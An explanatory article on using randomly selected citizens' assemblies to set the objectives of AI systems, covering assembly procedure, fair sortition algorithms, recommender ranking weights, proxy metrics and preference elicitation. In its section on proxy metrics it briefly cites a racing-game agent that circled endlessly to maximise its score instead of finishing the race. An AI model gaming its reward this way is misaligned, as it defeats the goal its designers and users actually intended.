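# Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot as a way to set the objectives of AI systems

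## Citizens' assemblies and the objectives of AI systems

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and write recommendations for whoever has the power to act on them. Filling a body by lottery instead of by election or appointment is called sortition. Athens filled most of its public offices this way in the fifth century BCE, as the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia recounts in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has recorded 733 modern assemblies and similar bodies in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. Organisers in Germany launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

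The best-known case is in Ireland, where parliament convened an assembly of 99 randomly chosen members. They spent several months in 2016 and 2017 considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion, a subject most politicians had avoided. A large majority recommended legalisation, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

Some researchers now propose asking citizens' assemblies what an AI system should try to achieve. AI companies have already taken part in related consultations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) mentions "alignment assemblies", organised with Anthropic and OpenAI, on what the public wants from AI. Whether an assembly can go further and set a system's goals depends on how assemblies work and on what those goals are.

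### How an assembly runs

The commissioner of an assembly, usually a public authority, convenes it, pays for it and receives its recommendations. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, publishes a guide to running them, with principles drawn from close to 300 earlier cases. It advises the commissioner to first promise publicly that it will respond to the recommendations or act on them. A separate organiser should then run the assembly at arm's length from the commissioner, with the final say over the process. The commissioner and organiser also agree on the remit, the question that members will answer, which should be neutral, plainly worded and tied to a specific problem. Budgets range from about $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

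The lottery then takes place in two rounds. The organiser sends thousands of invitations to people or households picked at random, and then draws the members from those who volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, got 1,727 volunteers and seated 110 of them. A plain draw from the volunteers would have produced an unrepresentative assembly, since 63% of them had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the British public. Organisers therefore set quotas for the second draw. For example, about 80% of the population lives in urban areas, so 88 of the 110 seats went to urban residents. Organisers use an algorithm to meet many quotas at once. They normally pay members for their time, and they cover travel and childcare.

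Before the first meeting, a group of specialists with differing views prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of experts and interested parties who will speak. DemocracyNext recommends that a senior figure from the body commissioning the assembly open the proceedings, and that members begin by agreeing on rules for working together and on the values that will guide their decisions. Members then hear the speakers, question them and ask for more speakers if they think a view is missing. Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where trained facilitators make sure everyone gets a chance to talk. The recommended minimum is four full days, though national assemblies have tended to take 15 to 25.

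Members draft their recommendations over several rounds. The commissioner may see a draft and ask what a passage means, but members decide the final wording. They then vote on each recommendation. DemocracyNext's guide sets the threshold at 75–80% support, but in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD study, Česnulaitytė found that assemblies most commonly decide by majority vote and often attach a minority report. Finally, members hand their report in person to the commissioner, who publishes it and replies.

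Members control only part of this sequence. Other people choose the question and the opening evidence, and decide what happens to the report.

### What assemblies, juries and polls produce

Practitioners use the names of these bodies loosely, and the most reliable way to tell them apart is by what each one finally produces. The averages below are Česnulaitytė's, from cases up to early 2020.

| Process | Members | Days of meetings | Output |
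|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed collective recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Collective recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey results before and after discussion |

A citizens' jury is in effect a short, small assembly, with the same phases of learning, deliberation and decision, and in everyday use "citizens' assembly" covers both. The averages for full assemblies come from only six cases, because the OECD classified five other bodies as juries, although they called themselves assemblies.

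James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised a different instrument, the deliberative poll, in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and sessions with experts. They then ask the original questions again. The result is the change in the answers. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

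Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree, and they cannot add an option that the survey left out. Members of a citizens' assembly have to find common ground and deliver what the OECD's Chwalisz calls "a collective and considered view". Suppose each group were asked what a social media feed should show. The poll might find that 62% of participants, after discussion, wanted fewer posts that make people angry. The assembly might write that the feed should show fewer such posts except where they carry news of public importance, and give its reasons. The percentage is easier to use in a calculation, but the written recommendation can include an exception that nobody had thought of when the process began. An engineer would then have to work out what counts as public importance.

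### What an AI system's objective is

An AI system's objective is what people build or train it to pursue. In the strictest sense it is an objective function, which *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines as the mathematical specification of what a system is meant to optimise or achieve. In a wider sense it also includes the weights given to competing goals and the limits the system must stay within.

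Facebook's feed is a good example, partly because Meta, its owner, has described how it works. The feed is a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user. According to Meta, the system collects the recent posts a user could see, then uses thousands of signals about the user and the posts to predict how likely the user is to comment on a post, share it, or say in a survey that it was worth their time. The system combines the results of more than 100 prediction models into a "relevance score" that largely determines the order of the posts. Somebody at the company has to decide how much each prediction counts. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula from earlier work in which a likely share weighs ten times as much as a likely "like".

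Those weights set the objective. Most platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, and *Bonsai* (2025) notes that this often conflicts with what users say they want. Brown points out that platforms also push down clickbait and low-quality news. How far they push it down is again a choice of weights.

Suppose a public hospital has one free slot for surgery and three patients who need it. Ana has waited eleven months. Ben is in the worst pain. Carla, by far the youngest, would gain the most years of good health. An algorithm that ranks patients by waiting time gives the slot to Ana, one that ranks by pain gives it to Ben, and one that ranks by expected benefit gives it to Carla. All three algorithms could work without error, and better data would not show which one the hospital ought to use. An algorithm that selects benefit claims for fraud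 checks involves a similar choice about how many honest claimants may wait for their money so that officials catch one more false claim.

Often the thing people care about cannot be measured, so designers use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Our invented hospital might estimate need from past appointments, and so rate a person who never manages to see a doctor as healthy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a real case in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score in a racing game went in circles and never finished the race. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where biased records of past arrests feed the system's predictions, and the communities most affected are least able to correct the system.

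### Making a system follow a norm, and choosing the norm

Gabriel separates the technical problem of making a system reliably follow a given value or principle from the normative problem of deciding which value or principle it should follow. The hospital's engineers face the technical problem when they try to measure pain accurately, and whoever decides that pain should outrank waiting time faces the normative one. Research has leaned heavily towards the technical problem, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025).

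Gabriel argues that a training method cannot answer the normative question by itself. If a system learns values from people's behaviour, it learns what they choose, and they may choose badly. Someone must also decide whose behaviour it learns from. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes the same point about two standard techniques, training a model on human ratings of its answers and training it on a written list of principles, often called an AI constitution. Either technique can use norms from a panel of philosophers or from the public, so someone must still decide who should supply them.

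The technical and normative problems are not cleanly separate. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical work first and add any values they like afterwards. A system that learns by maximising a numerical reward can fairly easily be given a goal such as "the greatest total benefit", but is much less suited to respecting an absolute right, which no amount of benefit may override. If he is right, an assembly could make a clear choice that builders can only approximate. LaCroix also objects that naming a normative problem does not show how to solve it. He treats alignment as a continuing matter of governance, since even a flawless objective can go wrong if nobody can check how the system acts on it.

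Someone has to make the normative choice. On the large platforms it is mostly company executives, under pressure from governments, according to the Belfer Center's 2021 report *Towards Platform Democracy*. Ethics experts could make it instead, but Steingrüber and Baum argue that reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so no expert can prove that their own answer is right. Giving the people affected a say might justify the choice politically where proof is unavailable, but they conclude that neither experts alone nor a democratic procedure alone may be enough.

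Letting every user set their own feed would be a simpler remedy. Meta already offers some controls of this kind, including buttons to see more or less of a type of post. The Belfer Center paper objects that one person's settings do nothing about harm to a whole community, and that few people use such settings. The objection is stronger for the hospital queue, where private settings can't resolve the conflict because moving one patient up moves another down.

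### The argument in six premises

The Belfer Center paper proposed that platforms hand questions of this kind, such as "What should recommendation engines reward?", to assemblies. It works through the question of which political advertisements Facebook should allow in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of the company, would give a fixed sum to an impartial organiser. He would commit Facebook in advance either to carry out every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70% of the vote, or to explain in detail why it has not carried out any that wins more than 50%. About 100 members, drawn by lot from American users and possibly from affected non-users, would then learn about the issue, deliberate and vote. The paper estimates that the process could take less than three months.

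This was a proposal, and its worked example is an easy case, because Facebook's staff can apply a rule about advertisements more or less as written. The weights inside a ranking system are further from ordinary language, and they change more often. For an assembly to set an objective of that sort, six conditions must all hold. Even a highly representative assembly changes nothing if the company doesn't act on its report. An assembly that fails one of the conditions cannot set an objective, but it may still give good advice about one.

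1. People chosen by lot can stand for those affected. This concerns the constituency, the population from which organisers draw the members. Facebook's feed has more than two billion users across the world, and a hospital's patients are older and sicker than the city around it, so even a perfect sample of one country or city may be a sample of the wrong people.

2. After learning, members can judge the trade-offs. They do not need to read code. They do need to grasp what a feed or a queue loses when one goal gains weight. Most of the evidence that the Belfer Center paper cites bears on this premise, and it comes from deliberation on matters of public policy and in divided societies, with no ranking system among them.

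3. The judgement is their own. Organisers choose the speakers and write the information kit, and facilitators steer the discussion. If those people, or the interests behind them, control the conclusions, the assembly has suffered capture, and the commissioner has found an expensive way of consulting its own organisers.

4. The question put to them includes the real objective. A company could ask an assembly how it should explain its feed to users and never ask what the feed should maximise. The members might answer very well and leave the objective exactly where it was.

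5. Their answer can be turned into something a system pursues. "Treat every patient with dignity" is a sound principle, but it does not tell an engineer whether Ana or Ben comes first. Someone has to translate it into measures, weights and limits, and can lose the meaning on the way.

6. The operator carries it out, and the body can revise it. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change its objective. It may also be the commissioner, as Facebook would be in the example above, and then it has a stake in the answer. Its promise can range from a polite reply to a binding commitment. Revision matters because a feed does not stand still: Meta warns that its own account of the ranking may go out of date, and people who post for a living adapt to whatever the system rewards, so a sensible weight can turn into a bad one within months.

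## What counts as specifying an objective

An assembly could tell a company that its feed should inform people, or it could give the company numbers for the ranking formula. Both are statements about the objective, but the first leaves the company far more room for interpretation. One way to judge how fully a statement specifies an objective is to ask how many possible systems it rules out. By that test there are at least five degrees: naming a value, ranking values, setting a limit, choosing a proxy metric and fixing weights.

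Naming a value is the least specific way to state an objective. If members write that a feed should be informative, nearly every existing feed complies, since each gives its users some information. Ranking values is slightly more specific. If members rank engagement above informativeness, and engineers measure both on the same scale, the engineers know that informativeness should get less weight, but not whether it should get nine-tenths of the weight on engagement or one-hundredth. Rankings can also be read too literally. "Safety before free expression" could mean that the smallest gain in safety justifies any loss of expression, which hardly anyone who agrees with the phrase would accept.

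A limit or prohibition settles only one point. "Do not recommend dieting videos to users who show signs of an eating disorder" needs no weight, although someone must still decide what counts as a sign. Limits can also be numerical. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reports that product teams often set "guardrails". For example, after making a news feed more diverse, a team may set a limit on how much later changes can reduce that diversity.

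Choosing a proxy metric means deciding what the system will count, such as the seconds a reader spends on an article. Setting weights means deciding how much each count matters, after which a computer can rank any two posts. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has been unusually open about its weights. Its 2023 formula made one reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the original author worth 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X left the weights out of its next release, in January 2026, "for security reasons". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X published its working weights on 13 August, and that a copied link then counted for 40 times as much as a like.

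X has kept adjusting these weights. Mick, a commentator who follows its code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" was −43.2 in August and −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Such a weight has meaning only alongside the other weights and the current prediction model. The most exact statement of an objective is therefore not always the best one for an assembly to make.

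### How a value gets into a ranking

Companies already turn values into numbers. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and other large recommenders and found a common three-step pattern of identification, operationalisation and adjustment.

Clickbait shows how the steps work. Early recommenders often showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy headlines over good articles. Identification happened when designers noticed the problem and defined a category for it. Operationalisation means finding a procedure that picks out instances of the category. Companies first tried simple measures such as dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the feed. Later they had people label examples of clickbait and used the labels to train a classifier, a model that could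 detect clickbait in new items. Adjustment means changing how much clickbait the feed contains. Designers can include a measure of clickbait in the training objective, favour product changes that reduce it, or rank individual items lower.

All three steps involve value judgements. These are easiest to see at identification, when somebody decides that clickbait is a problem. Stray and colleagues point out that designers deal with the problems most visible to them, which favours their own moral views and issues that affect their social circles. During operationalisation, whoever writes the instructions for labellers decides whether a teasing headline on a good article counts as clickbait. During adjustment, somebody decides how many clicks the company will give up.

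The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues works through a similar case, a news service that wants more political diversity. Its designers might ask raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The answers depend heavily on how raters interpret "constructive", since a rater who finds a position intolerable is unlikely to use that word for an article defending it. If diversity then rises and engagement falls, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks*, Stray has described optimisation in large companies as more like a negotiation between teams watching different metrics than like one algorithm pursuing one target.

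An assembly that takes part only in identification can therefore raise a new concern but have no say in how it is handled. Outsiders have occasionally had a larger role. The 2021 study describes a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and the organisations that need it. Researchers questioned drivers, donors, recipients and staff, and used the answers to build a model of each person's preferences. They then combined the models' rankings using the Borda voting rule, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking. They reported that food was better distributed and that people saw the new system as fairer. However, these participants had direct experience of the service, which most members of a randomly chosen assembly would lack.

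### Finding a weight by comparing cases

Few people could say what weight informativeness should have. The right number depends on the scale. If engineers score informativeness from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the same policy needs a weight one-hundredth the size. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), a study of how to prioritise COVID-19 patients, notes that people find it hard to state how strong a preference is, but that researchers generally agree people can rank options fairly reliably.

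Suppose a feed ranks posts by this formula, where both measures run from 0 to 1 and an assembly has to settle the weight *w*:

score = predicted engagement + *w* × informativeness

| Post | Predicted engagement | Informativeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 + 0.2*w* |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 + 0.8*w* |
| C | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.5*w* |
| D | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.10 + 0.9*w* |

Members first compare A with B and rank B higher. Then 0.20 + 0.8*w* must exceed 0.30 + 0.2*w*, so 0.6*w* must exceed 0.10, and *w* must be more than about 0.17. This choice gives up 0.10 of engagement for 0.6 of informativeness. Choosing D over C would be a worse trade-off, giving up 0.30 of engagement for only 0.4 of informativeness. If members prefer C, then 0.4*w* must be less than 0.30, so *w* must be below 0.75.

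Two judgements about particular posts have narrowed *w* to between 0.17 and 0.75, although nobody in the room has named a number. Judging another pair of posts, one with 0.23 less engagement and 0.5 more informativeness than the other, would cut the remaining range almost in half, because the two posts tie when *w* is 0.46.

Members may also give answers that no weight can satisfy. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C needs a *w* that is both below 0.17 and above 0.75. A facilitator can ask whether they answered carelessly or care about something the formula leaves out, such as whether post C is cruel.

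In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues used the same principle to find weights for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked 26 people to choose between pairs of outcomes for the whole transplant system. Six measures described each outcome, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm used earlier answers to choose each new pair, so that it could narrow down the possible weights. Respondents needed between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and at most 0.12 for each other measure. The researchers tested each person's weights on ten new comparisons, and the weights predicted about 76% of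 the answers.

So people can arrive at usable weights that they probably could not have stated at the start. However, the respondents came from academic communities and did not deliberate, and the researchers dropped anyone who did not finish. The respondents also disagreed a good deal. The weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people cared about it very much and many hardly at all. The researchers settled this disagreement by taking the mean, which is only one way to do it.

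Exact weights may matter less than expected. In a simulation with data from 2019, the current US policy reached 66% of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, and a policy trained on the respondents' weights reached 95%. But a crude policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement came from pursuing the goal that respondents put first. The last three points still mattered, because they included a rise from 60.8% to 66.2% in the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities.

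Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people whether patient A or patient B should get a heart, because they think doing so mistakes the means for the end. They argue that people should say what the system ought to achieve overall, and a computer should work out the rule that achieves it. Their objection also applies to posts A and B, since someone might prefer B on its own and still dislike a feed full of posts like it. An assembly could instead compare two versions of a month on the platform. In one, people spend 40 minutes a day there and half of them can name a candidate in their local election. In the other, they spend 30 minutes and two-thirds can. But somebody has to predict those outcomes. The transplant researchers had a simulator and records going back to 1987 to do this, whereas Stray and colleagues in 2022 called the effect of recommenders on their users a major open problem.

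Comparisons can also check what people say in the abstract. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) reports an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. Participants chose between bundles of projects and separately ranked five principles described in words. On the whole, the choices and the rankings matched poorly. The top of the ranking was more reliable. In one version of the experiment, the principle that participants ranked first was, for 83% of them, one of the two best supported by their own choices. An assembly that only ranks values may therefore identify the most important one correctly but misorder the rest.

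*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a more basic worry about making people choose from a fixed set of options. It questions three assumptions behind the practice: that people have settled preferences over the options, that those preferences capture everything they value, and that adding the preferences up shows what is best for the group. Deliberation partly answers this criticism, because members of an assembly can change their minds and ask why every pair of posts forces them to choose between a lively post and a useful one.

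The assembly would still depend on whoever defines informativeness. Suppose it settles on a weight of 0.5, so that post A scores 0.40 and post B, a notice that a local school may close, scores 0.60. Stray and colleagues mention three kinds of news that a system might try to deliver: news on topics that have interested the user, news of events that affect the user's life, and news that gives the user a chance to help others. As of 2022, they wrote, nobody had effectively translated such ideas into algorithmic terms. If engineers choose effects on the user's life, the notice might well get its informativeness score of 0.8 for a parent at the school. If they choose past interest, and this parent has never opened a story about schools, the notice might get 0.3. Post B's total would then drop to 0.35, below post A's, even though the weight hasn't changed.

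### When a proxy defeats the value

A measure that is sound when an assembly approves it can fail because the system optimises it. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it. When teachers teach to the test, for instance, scores become a less reliable measure of what pupils have learned.

Suppose engineers estimate informativeness from the number of sources a post cites, because careful posts have tended to cite more. The ranking system then favours posts with many citations, including those that have them for some other reason. Writers notice this and add links. A post whose real informativeness is 0.2 can now get a measured score of 0.8. If the assembly gives informativeness a weight *w* of 0.2, the added links raise the post's overall score by 0.12; if *w* is 0.7, they raise it by 0.42. Writers therefore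 gain more from faking the proxy for a value when the assembly gives that value more weight.

Replacing a failed proxy can cause a different failure. Stray and colleagues warn that a company that switches from counting clicks to counting time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction, which is harder to measure. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook began to take account of "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being, but by the time of the 2021 study it had published nothing on the outcome. Some proxies are unfair to begin with. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate theirs.

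Many companies now survey a small sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Stray and colleagues see this as an emerging way to align recommenders with human values, but stress that the predictions are also proxies, which staff must keep checking against new survey answers. An assembly that approves a proxy should record what the proxy stands for and what evidence would show that it had failed. For example, if members write only "reward cited sources", nobody has grounds to object when the feed fills with links.

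### Decisions on the way to an objective

Other people make many of the choices that shape a formula before engineers tune it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the points in an AI system's development at which the people affected could have a say. The first is whether to build the system for a given use at all, followed by data collection, data labelling, the type of model and the training objective. Later points are fine-tuning (where developers may train a model on written principles), the decision to deploy, and adjustments while the system is running.

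Nearly every item on this list involves questions of value (what matters and how much), fact (what is or would be the case) and engineering (how to build something that works). One example is the algorithm that selects benefit claims for fraud checks.

| Decision | Value | Fact | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | May software decide who comes under suspicion? | How much fraud do staff miss now? | Can any model do better with the records available? |
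| Data | Which private records may officials use? | Do the records cover all groups equally well? | How can staff join and clean them? |
| Labels | Does an honest mistake on a form count as fraud? | What did the claimant do? | How should software combine conflicting labels? |
| Type of model | Must claimants be able to get a reason? | How much accuracy does a simpler model lose? | Which models can the agency run and maintain? |
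| Training objective | How many honest people may wait for each false claim found? | How many errors occur at each setting? | Which formula can the training process optimise? |

The value questions naturally fall to an assembly, and sometimes they separate cleanly from the technical ones. Suppose the agency can check the 1,000 most suspicious claims and find 100 false ones, or check 3,000 and find 150. The extra checks catch 50 more false claims and make 1,950 more honest people wait, or 39 for each additional false claim. Statisticians can supply those figures, members can decide that 39 is too many and set a limit of, say, 20, and engineers can then set the cut-off to match. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a procedure based on the median for settling disagreements about the number, so that a few extreme answers cannot skew the result.

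Labels are a more awkward case because they look like facts. The agency has a file of old cases that investigators marked as fraud, though some of those claimants had only misread a form. An engineer who trains the system on that file also adopts the investigators' idea of fraud. When labellers disagree, developers can take a vote and keep one label, or they can keep the full spread of opinion as a "soft label". A vote makes more sense for settling a fact, such as whether a claimant hid income, than for deciding whether misreading a form should count as fraud.

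Choosing the type of model can look like a purely technical decision even when it involves values. A complex model might catch more fraud without giving claimants a reason they could contest. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion. They propose either letting people choose among the models powerful enough for the task, or using people's preferences to rule out undesirable ones. But someone has to decide which models are powerful enough, and a developer who dislikes simple models can set a standard that none of them meets. Assembly members would need an engineer from outside the agency to check the standard.

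The sorting therefore works better for individual questions than for whole decisions. If an operator lets an assembly set the training objective but leaves the labels and the model to its engineers, the operator still makes some of the value judgements. Bachmann and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but no trials, so their work does not show how many of these questions an assembly could handle in practice.

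### What to leave to experts

Xiyue (2026) argues in a forum post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, since this calls for reflection and their slowness does no harm. They are also a natural choice for reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are less suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which is urgent and highly specialised and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act quickly, but within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.

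Xiyue gives reasons for this division but little evidence. The main example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while debating who should bear the burden. They were largely choosing how to meet a goal that others had set, which suggests that assemblies can do more than state values.

Diagnosis is also harder to separate from judgement than the post implies. Suppose a feed spreads a false rumour about a polling station on election day. Engineers can trace the ranking change that caused it, but someone must first decide that this was an incident and not the feed working as intended. If the company's designers decide, the problems they fail to notice will never reach a review. An assembly that later judges the company's conduct will also depend on the engineers' account of what happened, unless it can call in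 its own investigator.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) propose a larger role for the public. They argue that the people a recommender system affects should help design the measures of its success and, in the fullest version, have an equal say in whether the results justify deploying it. They concede that even experienced designers can find such measures hard to interpret, that researchers still need to develop methods for sharing the work, and that it will probably have to start with small systems.

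Large platforms also make too many decisions for an assembly to vote on each one. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a panel discussion, Stray, who favours consulting small groups of citizens to settle policy, said that platforms test thousands of changes to their recommenders every year. Members could instead decide which measures to protect, how far each may fall, and which kinds of change are important enough for the company to bring back to them.

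## Who random selection puts in the room

Organisers need the second, balanced draw from a pool of volunteers because people can refuse to attend. If attendance were compulsory, organisers could draw an assembly directly from the population and expect a fair cross-section. Whether the members can represent the people an AI system affects depends largely on who refuses and which population organisers invited.

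### Who accepts

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 cases in the OECD's database with a reported rate, and the rate was below 11% in nine out of ten of them. Organisers count acceptance differently. Recruiters for a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the acceptance rate was 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

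Refusals can skew an assembly because they are not random. Research that Spada and Peixoto cite found that people refuse because they are busy, dislike public meetings, doubt their own political competence or expect the assembly to change nothing. People who accept therefore tend to be confident and have time to spare. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that in Lisbon, where organisers did not balance the draw, members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. A field experiment on an Austrian assembly, reported in *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024), found that participants were also unrepresentative in a personality trait called locus of control, the degree to which people believe that they control what happens to them.

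A plain lottery among the volunteers would reproduce these differences in the assembly. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a climate assembly with 100 seats. If 18% of the public is not very concerned about climate change but only 5% of the volunteers feel that way, a plain lottery will seat about five such people instead of 18.

### Balancing the draw fairly

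Quotas correct the imbalance by giving some volunteers a much better chance of a seat than others. In the pool for Climate Assembly UK, about 1,090 of the 1,727 volunteers had the highest level of education, but their share of the population entitled them to only about 30 of the 110 seats. Their average chance of a seat was about 3%, compared with 12 or 13% for everyone else.

Some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is unavoidable, but the software that organisers used until recently created far more than necessary. It picked members one at a time, each at random from a group that the assembly still lacked. According to Scientific American, this method gave some volunteers for Climate Assembly UK less than a 0.03% chance of selection, although the same quotas could have been met while guaranteeing everyone at least a 2.6% chance.

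*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that provides this guarantee. It assigns a probability to each panel, meaning a possible assembly that meets all the quotas. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities to make the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, before drawing one panel. Because there are far too many panels to list, the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding whichever one would most improve fairness, until no addition helps.

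Suppose eight people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate.

| | Graduate | Non-graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Dora, Ella, Fay | Kate |
| Men | Liam | Hugo, Ivan, Jack |

Kate can serve only with Liam, while Dora, Ella and Fay can each serve with Hugo, Ivan or Jack. That makes ten possible pairs. If organisers picked one at random, Kate and Liam would each have a 10% chance and everyone else 30%. LEXIMIN can give all eight people a 25% chance by drawing from four pairs with equal probability: Kate and Liam, Dora and Hugo, Ella and Ivan, Fay and Jack.

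Real volunteer pools rarely allow everyone an equal chance of selection. In data from ten assemblies, Flanigan and colleagues found that the volunteer least likely to be chosen under LEXIMIN had between 26% and 65% of the chance an equal lottery would have given. Under the older software, at least one volunteer had almost no chance of being chosen in nine of the ten assemblies. By June 2021, one British organisation alone had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

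Drawing from so few panels has a drawback, because it rules out many combinations of people. Suppose Dora and Hugo are the only renters among the eight. The four-pair lottery will then seat two renters or two homeowners, never one of each. If the algorithm instead spread the remaining 75% evenly over all nine pairs that exclude Kate and Liam, everyone would still have a 25% chance, and a renter would sit with a homeowner a third of the time. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found the same problem in data from 86 real lotteries. They removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked whether the draw could still meet those quotas by chance. In many cases the standard LEXIMIN software had no chance of meeting them, even though suitable panels existed. Software that spread the probability as widely as possible did better.

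The public also needs a way to check that a lottery took place. Between 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish assembly through personal connections, which gave opponents a reason to question the assembly's recommendations. For a panel in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. In *Sortition and its Principles*, Gąsiorowska (2023) reviewed 29 assemblies in nine European countries and found that almost all were representative of their populations, but that some selection processes were far from random.

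### Replacing members who drop out

Some members drop out just before the first meeting, when it is too late to recruit anyone new. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Dropout rates were higher among the young, among Indigenous people and racial minorities, and among those with the least schooling or less settled housing. An assembly that meets its quotas at selection can therefore lose some of the people those quotas were meant to include.

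Organisers often keep alternates, and some select a duplicate panel. Assos and colleagues instead use records of past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. Their algorithm simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and searches for the alternates who would, on average, bring the assembly closest to its quotas. If the members most likely to leave are young renters, it will tend to choose young renters as alternates.

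In simulations based on three US assemblies, a reserve half the size of the panel worked as well as a free choice from the whole pool. The advantage was less clear with the people who actually dropped out of those assemblies. No method was consistently best, probably in part because the estimates were poor for two of the assemblies.

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, object that this approach ignores whether volunteers have equal chances of selection, since it often makes a particular volunteer certain to be picked. They design the original panel to withstand dropouts while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection within limits that organisers choose. Tighter limits make the chances more equal but leave the assembly further from its quotas after dropouts.

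### What size and quotas can do

If everyone invited accepted, the members would be a random sample of the whole population. The chance that a group making up a share *p* of the population has nobody in an assembly of *n* people would then be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 5% of the population and an assembly of 40, that is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member, 40 seats | Chance of no member, 100 seats |
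|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% |

The median body in the OECD's database has 40 members, and three-quarters have fewer than 78. In bodies this small, a minority group can be left out or badly outnumbered. In a 40-seat assembly, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a 40% chance of having one member or none.

Quotas can guarantee seats for a group, but they do not guarantee combinations of attributes. An assembly can meet one quota for people over 65 and another for people without a degree, yet include nobody over 65 without a degree. Spada and Peixoto calculate that covering every combination of age, income, education, region and gender would take at least 1,250 members, if gender had two categories and the other attributes had five equal categories each.

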